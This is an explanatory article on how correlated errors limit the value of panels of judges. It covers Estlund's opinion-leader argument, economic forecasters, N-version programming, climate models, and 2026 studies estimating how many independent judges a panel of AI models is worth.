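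The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994) that even an opinion leader can help a group. John Rawls had said that voters are clearly not independent, because discussion influences them. Estlund replied that a shared influence does not by itself rule out independence, because two voters can be influenced by the same leader and still be right independently of each other.

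In his example, the leader is right 80% of the time, and each of two followers agrees with the leader 60% of the time. The table shows the probability of each outcome.

| | Both followers right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Leader wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Each follower is right 60% of the time, and both are right 36% of the time, which equals 0.6 × 0.6, so they are still independent of each other. Estlund compares them with voters who ignore the leader and are right only 55% of the time.

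This only works if followers know something about when to follow. Estlund shows that if the leader's accuracy, the followers' accuracy and their rate of agreement are all at least 0.5, then for this to work the followers must be right at least as often as they agree with the leader. Suppose a reader votes with the *New York Times* editorials 70% of the time and chooses the exceptions at random. If the editorials are right 70% of the time, this reader is right only 58% of the time and doesn't meet the condition. Another reader might spot the newspaper's blind spots or the commercial pressures on it, and so disagree when the editorials are wrong. The judges who copy a leader at random in the 1989 model are like the first reader.

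Even so, Estlund's example does not extend to an electorate. When the leader is right, the two followers' votes have a correlation of −0.28, which offsets their perfect correlation when the leader is wrong. Five or more interchangeable judges can't all have a correlation of −0.28 with each other, since the minimum for five is −0.25. In a large group the offset nearly disappears, so followers' votes are positively correlated overall if they do better when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. The main exception is a leader who is always right, because voters can follow that leader as much as they like without their votes becoming dependent.

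Good leaders also tend to attract more copying. *Are good leaders truly good?* (Cato and Inoue, 2022) begins with perfectly rational voters who each have a private clue and know how reliable the leader is. A voter whose clue conflicts with the leader's opinion should side with whichever is more reliable. If the leader is more reliable, everybody votes with the leader, and the group is only as accurate as the leader. If the voters' clues are more reliable, everybody ignores the leader, and the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. A leader slightly more reliable than the voters can therefore make a large electorate much less accurate than a slightly less reliable leader would, even though each voter makes the best use of the available information.

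Cato and Inoue then relax the assumption of perfect rationality. Voters with a private competence of 0.55 copy a leader of competence 0.8 with probability 0.2, and a leader of competence 0.6 with probability 0.05. Only the first copying rate exceeds the threshold of 0.09. In a committee of 21, the group with the better leader is more accurate, at about 78% against 68%. In an electorate of 1,001, it is less accurate, at 80% against 97%. The copying rates are assumptions, and the result depends on their rising quickly enough with the leader's competence.

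Dependence can also make majority voting the wrong rule. Pivato reports that Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman showed in 1984 that, for certain patterns of correlation, a *nonmonotonic* rule can be more reliable than a majority. Under such a rule, an extra vote for an option can make it lose. In the least accurate of the three-judge groups at the start of this section, all three judges are right on 49.6% of questions, and exactly one is right on 39.6%. The best policy is to accept their verdict when they agree and side with the lone dissenter when they split. This rule is right 89% of the time, compared with 60% for the majority.

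Nobody should adopt such a rule without a long record of how the judges err. The rule would be right only 36% of the time for the most accurate of the three-judge groups, which has the same competence and correlation.

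## How independent are human experts and separately built systems?

Experts who work separately still make many of the same mistakes. Studies that measure this directly find correlations of about 0.4 to 0.85 between their errors, so a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than three independent judges. Separately written computer programs and climate models also share errors, even when their developers work at different institutions.

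### Economists, expert panels and volunteers

Economists have predicted US output growth and inflation every quarter since 1968 for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs with about 40 participants. Diebold and colleagues estimated the correlation between forecasters' errors using forecasts up to 2023. For forecasts one to four quarters ahead, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.84 for growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation.

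These high correlations can arise without economists copying one another. No data available in early 2019 pointed to a pandemic in 2020, so every forecaster missed the slump that followed. Diebold and colleagues also suggest that growth forecasts are alike because simple extrapolation from recent growth is hard to beat, whereas inflation is harder to model and forecasts of it vary more. The distinction matters when choosing a panel, because a forecaster with a new method might correct the errors of a shared method but could not have foreseen the pandemic. How much each cause contributes can't be determined from the correlation alone.

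Diebold and colleagues looked at ten forecasters' errors in predicting growth from 2010 to 2019. All but two of the 55 variances and covariances were within 10% of the median, so the correlation was spread across the group and no forecaster stood apart.

In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) measured the correlation among 698 experts on 40 panels in many fields. Each expert had given a median and a 90% range for quantities whose true values were known or later became known. For each answer, Cooke found the percentile of the expert's distribution at which the true value fell. If it fell at the 90th percentile, for example, the expert's median was much too low. The average correlation between two experts' percentiles was 0.39. Percentiles suit this purpose because a few estimates were wrong by enormous factors, which would dominate a correlation between raw errors.

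*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) does not report correlations, but its results imply rough values. The paper uses 40 sets of laboratory data, in which about 1,400 people privately estimated quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices. It also uses about 28,000 economic forecasts. The absolute error of the group's average was 37% lower than that of its average member in the laboratory, and 21% lower for the economists. If errors are normally distributed, averaging 2.5 and 1.6 independent judges, respectively, would reduce error by the same amounts.

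| Group | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| 40 economists forecasting growth (Diebold and colleagues) | 0.80–0.84 | 1.2 |
| 40 economists forecasting inflation (Diebold and colleagues) | 0.58–0.65 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Economists forecasting six indicators (Mannes and colleagues) | about 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Panels averaging 17 experts (Cooke) | 0.39 | 2.3 |
| Groups averaging 35 volunteers (Mannes and colleagues) | about 0.4 | 2.5 |

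The rows for economists all draw on the same survey, so they do not independently confirm one another. The volunteers shared no professional training and had no contact during the task, yet 35 of them were equivalent to only two or three independent judges.

If the benefits of averaging level off so quickly, it may help to drop the weaker judges. Mannes and colleagues ranked judges by past accuracy and averaged only the top few. Among the economists, averaging the three who had done best in the previous period gave an error 25% below a typical forecaster's, compared with 21% for averaging the whole panel and 15% for using the previous period's single best forecaster. Relying on one top forecaster is risky. The economist who topped a *Wall Street Journal* ranking in the second half of 2005 came 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation in the next half-year, on a panel of about 50. According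 to Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll recommends selecting judges this way mainly when there are 30 to 100 people to ask. Selection helps because the chosen judges are more accurate, and they need not be more independent than the rest.

A group's average can be more accurate than nearly all of its members even when their errors are highly correlated. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to predict how 15 incentives would affect people's effort in an experiment, and the average prediction was more accurate than 96% of the experts. But if all the experts were equally accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would still have a mean squared error 20% lower than any single expert's, and over enough questions it would beat them all.

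Broomell and Budescu propose a model of why judges' opinions are correlated, in which each judge combines several *cues*, or pieces of evidence. The correlation between cues is central to the correlation between two judges, which also depends on the number of cues, how sharply the judges distinguish between cues, the weights they give them and how consistently they apply those weights.

Two judges can therefore be highly correlated even if they never look at the same evidence. Suppose that any two economic indicators have a correlation of 0.3. If two analysts each rely on a different indicator, their opinions also have a correlation of 0.3. If each averages five indicators, with none in common, the correlation rises to 0.68, because averaging reduces the variation peculiar to each indicator but keeps what they share. If part of that correlation is shared error, consulting more indicators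 of the same kind does not remove it.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers who build safety-critical systems sometimes have several teams write the same program, run all the versions together and act on the majority's output. The method is called *N-version programming*. Its advocates expected that teams working separately would seldom make the same mistake.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project, and Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after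 it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so they rejected independence.

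The usual effective number is misleading here. The average correlation between two programs' failures was only about 0.02, which makes the 27 programs equivalent to about 18 independent ones. But when failures are this rare, even a tiny correlation makes them coincide much more often. The average pair failed together on 13 inputs in a million, about 36 times as often as independent programs would have. A majority vote of three programs fails only when at least two fail together, so its failure rate rises by roughly the same factor.

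| Failures per million inputs | One program | Majority of three, if independent | Majority of three, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson's 27 programs | 702 | 1 | 37 |
| NASA's 20 programs | about 6,000 | about 100 | about 200 |

Voting among three of Knight and Leveson's programs still cut the failure rate to about 1/19 that of a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1/700 that of a single program.

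The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students. They argued that the students in the class project had worked too casually, and that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults before the test. They also cited their own experiment, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Only one pair of identical faults was found among the 82 that the teams removed before acceptance.

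Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults, as many of theirs did. The critics had published no analysis of whether their own programs' failures coincided. Knight and Leveson also objected that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. Better evidence came from NASA, which had 20 programs written at four universities using methods close to those of the critics. The NASA team, which included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

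NASA's three-program majorities failed only about twice as often as independence would predict, compared with more than 30 times as often in the earlier experiment. The excess over the predicted failure rate therefore varies a lot between projects, and two experiments are too few to say why. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied.

One of the critics' points has some merit. They argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failing programs make the *same* error, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every case in which a majority failed. The difference matters when a system can safely stop. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed, so two different errors would have stopped the trains without causing a collision. An aircraft's flight controls often have no safe way to stop, and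 then a majority that fails in several different ways is as useless as one that fails in the same way.

US regulators expect critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently at that level of reliability. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, and a correlation far too small to detect in a feasible test could still account for most of a system's failures. N-version programming, which combines several separately written versions of a program, was long rare because of its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models can write many versions cheaply.

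### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate projections often average the results of many models built by research centres around the world. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared how well 24 leading models simulated broad features of the twentieth-century climate, and used two methods to estimate how much distinct information the set contained. Both methods gave an effective number of models much smaller than 24, and each model they added brought less new information than the one before.

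Some of the overlap arises because a few centres contributed more than one model. But Pennell and Reichler found that this did not explain all of it, and that the whole set of models shared similarities. They warned that the usual ways of interpreting such sets could make climate predictions overconfident.

In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped climate models by how similarly their temperature and rainfall varied across space and time in *control simulations*, which are runs where outside influences such as greenhouse gases don't change. Models from the same institution were similar, as were successive versions of one model and models that used versions of the same atmospheric component. Modellers often reuse existing components because writing new ones takes years, so a new model from a different institution can inherit an older model's errors.

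Since then, climate scientists have proposed giving less weight to models that duplicate others. Suppose, for example, that ten of 24 models are close relatives whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, and that every other pair has a correlation of 0.3. The simple average of all 24 is worth 2.4 independent models. If we first average the ten relatives and count their average as one model, the result is worth 2.9. No set of weights can raise it above 3.3, because all 24 models share some errors that weighting can't remove.

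Deciding which models are duplicates is also hard. Weights based on how similar the models' outputs are can penalize two models because both are accurate. Weights based on shared code avoid this problem, but they don't account for similarities between models whose developers wrote separate code using the same approximations.

Pennell and Reichler's effective number is based on the models' errors in simulating the past climate. Models that make different errors about the twentieth century could still share an error about a much warmer world, and nobody can yet check their projections for 2100.

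### Why separation was not enough

Programs written in different states still tended to fail on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 2,297 of the million inputs and one from California failed on 936. If their failures were independent, we would expect both to fail on about two inputs, but both failed on 325. Differences in professional experience didn't make failures independent either. A program by a Californian student with more than ten years of experience and one by a Virginian with none had correlated failures.

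Recruiting people from different backgrounds may not help much either. According to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions*, Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett formed groups of eight from people who had completed nine judgment tasks. Mixing people of different gender, race, religion and interests made a group's average only slightly more accurate. People can think alike or quite differently whether or not their backgrounds are similar.

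The separate teams all had the same problem to solve. When Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Four of the 27 had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Climate modellers also share a difficulty, because most clouds are too small for global models to simulate directly and each team has to approximate them.

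Shared training and methods add to the correlation in errors that difficulty causes. The cosine mistake comes naturally to someone who has learned trigonometry but not numerical analysis. Economists learn similar models and read the same data releases, and climate modellers reuse parts of each other's models.

Careless slips were closer to independent. One program contained a function that sometimes returned no value, and another used the wrong index to look up a number. Each fault caused hundreds of failures, but such slips seldom coincide with another programmer's, so the other programs can outvote them.

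Knight and Leveson suggest that slips are also the faults that compilers and tests are most likely to catch. If so, careful checking improves each program but increases the proportion of remaining errors that the programs share. The UCLA experiment fits this pattern: two of the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance were identical, compared with two of the 11 that they found afterwards. Eleven faults are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that careful judges may be further from independence on their remaining errors than careless ones.

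Some human judgments are also less correlated than the forecasts. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the logical relation between two sentences are worth four to six independent judges, about twice as many as a panel of nine AI models is worth. Experts in a field seem to agree more on a best guess than on how wrong it could be. In Cooke's panels, the experts' medians tended to be too high or too low together, but whether one expert's 90% range contained the truth was much less predictive of whether another's did.

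That makes it useful to ask experts for ranges as well as single figures. Cooke reports that in an earlier comparison of 49 panels, combining the experts' full distributions gave far smaller percentage errors than averaging their medians. He also found that when a panel's experts were generally good at judging their own uncertainty, those who agreed most with their colleagues about it tended to be the most accurate, but when the panel was generally poor at it, those who agreed least did better.

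## How independent are AI models from different developers?

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. In most panels measured in 2026, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.33 to 0.6. With correlations that high, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to no more than about three independent judges. But these studies count any disagreement with the answer key as an error, so a few mistakes in the key can produce much of the measured correlation between the most accurate models.

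### Nine models and a hundred annotators

Kohli, a researcher at Apple, published the most detailed measurement in May 2026. It relies on *natural language inference*, a task in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "A man is playing the violin on a stage" implies that a man is making music but leaves open whether he is a professional. Two of its three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, have this form. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge reads two observations and picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between them.

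Earlier researchers had collected 100 human labels for every item, and Kohli treated the most common label as the right answer. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, a third from those the annotators agreed on most and a third from those they agreed on least. Nine models from seven developers then labelled every item. OpenAI and Meta each had two models, while Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek each had one.

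On MNLI, the main dataset, the models were wrong on 28% to 36% of items. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across the 36 pairs, with an average of 0.391, so the panel's effective number was

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Five of the nine models were already worth 1.96 on average, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth 2.6.

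Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if its members had voted independently. Kohli first measured how often each model gave each label, for each correct label and each of the three difficulty levels. If a model answered "contradiction" on 60% of the hard items where that was correct, the simulated model did so with probability 0.6 on every such item, whatever the other eight answered. Kohli drew all nine votes 10,000 times per item and took the majority each time. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time.

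That is higher than the 87% that nine independent judges with an average competence of 0.675 would reach on yes-or-no questions, because MNLI has three labels and four correct votes can win if the other five are split.

The real panel was right on 72.0% of the MNLI items. The table gives results for all three datasets and for RewardBench, where the judge must pick the better of two replies to each prompt.

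| Percentage right | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Nine independent votes (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

On MNLI, the majority was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the average member but no better than the best one. Three independent models of the same competence would have been right about 79% of the time if their wrong votes fell equally on the other two labels. The accuracy-equivalent number of the nine models is therefore between one and three, closer to one. On the other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but a user without the right answers could not have known which model was best.

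Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been with independent votes. All nine models agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with about 99.98% expected from independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and on 29 of those they gave the same wrong label. With independent votes, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items on which the models disagreed.

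Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, using ten labels drawn at random from the hundred for each item. This method favours people over the models in two ways. It treats the majority label as the right answer, so a mistake that most annotators share counts as correct. It also draws each label separately, so the simulated annotators are independent of one another on any given item. The figures show that the models depart from majority opinion on the same items more often than individual people do, but not that people judge the truth more independently.

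Kohli then tried to improve on a simple majority. One method, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement alone. It closed 10.5% of the gap between the real and the simulated panel on AlphaNLI, but was less accurate than a simple majority on MNLI. Weighting the models by their known accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI. A method that also accounts for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but was worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI, so Kohli set it aside as unstable. No other method closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset.

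Kohli concludes that the correlated models, rather than the algorithm, are the bottleneck. This is a little too strong, because giving all the weight to the best single model would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Weighting by accuracy probably failed because the weights were so similar. On MNLI, the models' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%.

Choosing models from different developers didn't help much. Two models from the same developer had an average correlation of 0.44 on MNLI, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the effective number of judges was 1.93, lower than for the full panel of nine models. Rewording the prompt, reversing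 the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94.

### Ambiguous items, newer models and faulty answer keys

Many of the 51 items that all nine models missed arguably have no right answer. Of the 51, 36 came from the third of items on which the annotators disagreed most, and on 22 of them no label was chosen by half the annotators. If several models read a sentence more literally than most people do, they would seem to share an error, though a careful reader might agree with them.

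Two of Kohli's results suggest that ambiguity is not the main cause. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 independent judges, which is more than 2.18 but far below 9. On RewardBench, where the answers do not depend on a vote among annotators, the panel was worth 1.99.

Most of Kohli's models were also old by the end of 2026. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, September 2026) used the same three datasets with 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3. This panel was worth 1.97 independent judges on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. A different panel of 32 models, judging whether online comments were toxic, was worth 1.68. These values imply average correlations of 0.43 to 0.58. Newer models may therefore be more correlated than Kohli's, but several developers had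 four or five models on the panel, and similarities between models from the same developer could account for some of the increase.

Li and colleagues point out that the effective number of judges depends on what we measure. If 60% of annotators chose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a panel whose votes split the same way would match human opinion exactly, yet 40% of its members would count as wrong. So they also asked how many randomly drawn human labels would match the annotators' overall opinion as closely as the panel did. It took 2.3 labels on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Another measure, based on how varied the models' departures from human opinion were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. It uses squared eigenvalues, like the climate science formula that overstates how much a group gains from averaging.

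The lowest count of independent judges for recent models comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). They gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of replies from RewardBench 2. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.41 independent judges. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% for three independent judges of the same competence. With three Gemini models added, the six were worth 1.88 independent judges. On 300 pairs about safety, the errors of the first three models had a correlation of 0.60, although the models were right only 71% of the time.

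Smaller models were more independent but much less accurate. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges from five small *open-weight* models (models that anyone can download) by giving each model two styles of prompt. The ten judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5 independent judges. Their majority was right on only 60% of the 400 pairs, partly because ties counted as wrong. The small models' errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the six stronger models. Different error rates explain part of this low correlation, since a model that is wrong on 34% of questions must make most of its mistakes where a model that is wrong on 8% is right. But those error rates would still allow a correlation as high as 0.41.

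A mistake in the answer key makes accurate models appear to err together. Suppose nine independent models each answer 95% of two-option questions correctly, and the key is wrong on 3% of the questions. On those questions, nearly every model gives the true answer, which is marked wrong. Each model appears to be wrong on 7.7% of all questions. Any two models both appear wrong on 2.95%, compared with 0.6% if their apparent errors were independent. The measured correlation is 0.33, so the nine models seem equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones.

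The effect is much smaller for weak models, whose real mistakes outnumber the faulty entries in the key. If the nine models were right only 65% of the time, the same key would produce a correlation of about 0.01. Hossain and colleagues tested their estimate by randomly flipping 1% to 10% of the answers, and the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used the ten judges made from small models, which were right about 63% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a large effect on GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Independent models that were right about 97% of the time would show a correlation of 0.56 if 5% of the key were wrong.

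This key is suspect because the answers in several categories come from older language models, which is why Kohli avoided the second version of RewardBench. On factual questions, for example, the answers reflect a consensus between GPT-4o and Claude. If newer models correctly reject an answer that the older ones accepted, they will seem to make the same mistake. This may not explain the whole correlation, because Kohli's nine models also had a correlation of 0.44 on the first version.

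### Questions with checkable answers

Fortuna and Bertalanič studied errors on estimation problems, such as how much water a city uses in a day, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (November 2026). They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They measured how far each answer was from the truth, in powers of ten, instead of only scoring it right or wrong.

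The errors of answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so one answer from each of the 15 models is equivalent to 1.6 independent answers. For answers from the same model the correlation was 0.91, so thirty of them are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question.

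Fortuna and Bertalanič found that, on any given question, copies of one model deviated from the model's usual answer independently of each other, so averaging removed those deviations as the theory predicts. But the deviations were small, and the model's usual answer was often wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Different models also tended to err in the same direction. All 15 overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated quantities above a billion. This pattern explained only about a sixth of the variation in a model's typical error across questions. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the effect of this pattern, different models' average errors on each question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each consisted of copies of one of the five, but no mixture was more accurate than a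 team of copies of the most accurate model.

An audit of the answer key found 29 of the 529 questions on which the models agreed with each other but differed from the key by a factor of more than 30. Four of these had answers that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing the 29 questions reduced the models' shared error by only about 5%, so faulty answers in the key do not explain the correlation here. But these models make large and frequent mistakes, and the same share of faulty answers would matter far more for a model that is right 95% of the time. The study did not include frontier models (the most capable available) or let any model reason at length.

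Other tests with fixed answers show similar overlap but give no effective number of judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

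At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the group as a whole knows the answers. This is weak evidence, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

The same effect may explain a finding in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which compares 67 models on mathematics, programming and science. If every model is wrong on a question, no way of choosing among their answers can be right. On questions that required a written answer, all the models were wrong 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. But this almost never happened when the same graduate-level science questions came with a list of options, probably because 67 models rarely all miss the right option out of a few. So how much models seem to fail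 together depends on the question format.

### Product listings and software packages

One panel did beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, used AI models to check 12,726 product descriptions in four languages. The panel had 21 judges, made by giving seven models from different developers three prompts each. Each judge decided whether a description confirmed a stated fact about the product, contradicted it or didn't settle the matter. A description that mentions a silver finish, for example, confirms that the product is silver but doesn't settle a claim about its weight.

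The errors of the 21 judges (seven models with three prompts each) had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges based on the same model and 0.34 between judges based on different models. By the formula for families of judges, seven models with one prompt each would be worth 2.3 independent judges, so the two extra prompts per model added only about 0.3.

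The majority was right on 95.2% of products, compared with 92.1% for the best judge and 88.0% for the average one. But the reference answers partly depended on the panel. A program had generated each description to fit an intended answer, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that answer without review when the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of products. An expert checked 400 of these cases and overturned 12. Allowing for such mistakes would reduce the panel's accuracy to about 93% and change the best judge's accuracy too. When the majority and the program made the same mistake, the method counted the majority as correct, so the judges' true correlation is probably somewhat higher than 0.36.

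In March, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*) had five small models judge which of 63,529 Linux software packages use cryptography, to help organisations find code that quantum computers may make unsafe. The variance in the number of yes votes per package was 3.1 times what it would have been if each vote were an independent draw with the same chance of being yes. Dividing five by 3.1, they concluded that the five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones, with a correlation of 0.52 between votes.

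Like Hogarth's formula, this calculation counts agreement on the correct answer as dependence. If 8% of packages use cryptography, and five models each classify 90% of packages correctly with independent errors, their votes have a correlation of 0.34, and the method would count the five models as 2.1 independent judges. The figure of 1.6 therefore doesn't show how correlated the models' errors were.

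On 390 packages that Hirsch and colleagues checked by hand, the models' majority vote was right 73% of the time and the best single model 76%. After the researchers rewrote the prompts to suit each model, both figures rose to 85%.

### Why the count is so often near two

The table lists these measurements. Its last column gives the maximum effective number of independent judges for a panel of any size with the same average correlation, which makes panels of different sizes easier to compare. The correlations for Li and colleagues are calculated from their effective numbers.

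| Study | Task | Judges | ρ | n_eff | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Language inference, three datasets | 9 models | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 | 2.6–3.0 |
| Kohli | Choosing the better reply | 9 models | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Language inference, three datasets | 32 models | 0.43–0.49 | 2.0–2.2 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Toxic comments | 32 models | 0.58 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
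| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better reply | 3 frontier models | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better reply | 6 frontier models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better reply | 10 judges from 5 small models | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Product descriptions | 21 judges from 7 models | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Numerical estimates | 15 small and medium models | 0.59 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
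| Hirsch and colleagues | Cryptographic software | 5 small models | 0.52 (votes, not errors) | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The formula makes these numbers look alike. Any correlation from 0.33 to 0.5 gives a ceiling between 3 and 2, and a panel of nine is already close to its ceiling, so panels with substantially different correlations can all have an effective count of about two. The studies also overlap, since Kohli used the same three language datasets as Li and colleagues, and many of the panels consist of models with similar accuracy. A ceiling of two or three does not hold for AI models in general. The ten judges made from small models had a ceiling of almost five, and the correlation between small and frontier models was close to zero.

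Differences in question difficulty also lower the effective number of judges, because they can correlate the errors of judges who answer each question independently. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation between separate answers from one model to these differences. They can have a large effect on different models too. Suppose a test consists of 80% easy questions, which each model gets right 98% of the time, and 20% hard ones, which each gets right 40% of the time. Even if the models answer each question independently, their errors over the whole test have a correlation of 0.46, and the effective number of independent judges cannot exceed 2.2, however many models are used.

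Whether to call that an artefact depends on how someone will use the models. The count of 2.2 is reasonable for a user who will face the same mixture of questions and can't tell which are hard, but it is far too low for a user whose questions are all easy.

Models tend to pick the same wrong option, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain their shared errors, since models that were merely guessing would spread their mistakes over several options. But a faulty answer key produces the same pattern, because models that find the true answer are all marked as choosing the same wrong one. The audits suggest that faulty keys matter little for weak and middling models, so most of their correlation probably comes from real mistakes. The strongest models make few errors, so faulty keys could raise their measured correlation well above the true one.

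## What makes AI models err alike?

AI models from different developers may make the same mistakes because they learned from the same web pages, were refined in similar ways, or learned from another model's answers, or because some questions mislead almost anyone. The evidence is strongest for misleading questions and similar refinement. Overlapping web text probably matters too, but no published experiment seems to have isolated its effect.

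Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the public web. In *post-training*, it learns to follow instructions and to give answers that people or other models rate highly.

### How often do two models choose the same wrong answer?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. The HuggingFace leaderboard had 349 models, mostly open-weight, and about 12,000 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had 71 models and about 14,000 questions with four options each.

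For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. This leaves out agreement on right answers, which is harmless. It also differs from the correlation ρ, which rises when two models are wrong on the same questions, even if their answers differ. Two models could have a ρ of zero and still give the same wrong answer every time they both err. Both measures matter to a panel, because wrong votes can outnumber right ones more easily when they all fall on one option.

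| Agreement when both models are wrong | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if they chose wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Two unrelated models of average accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Added if they share a developer | 7 points | 2 points |
| Added if they share a base architecture | 8 points | not recorded |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5 points | 14 points |

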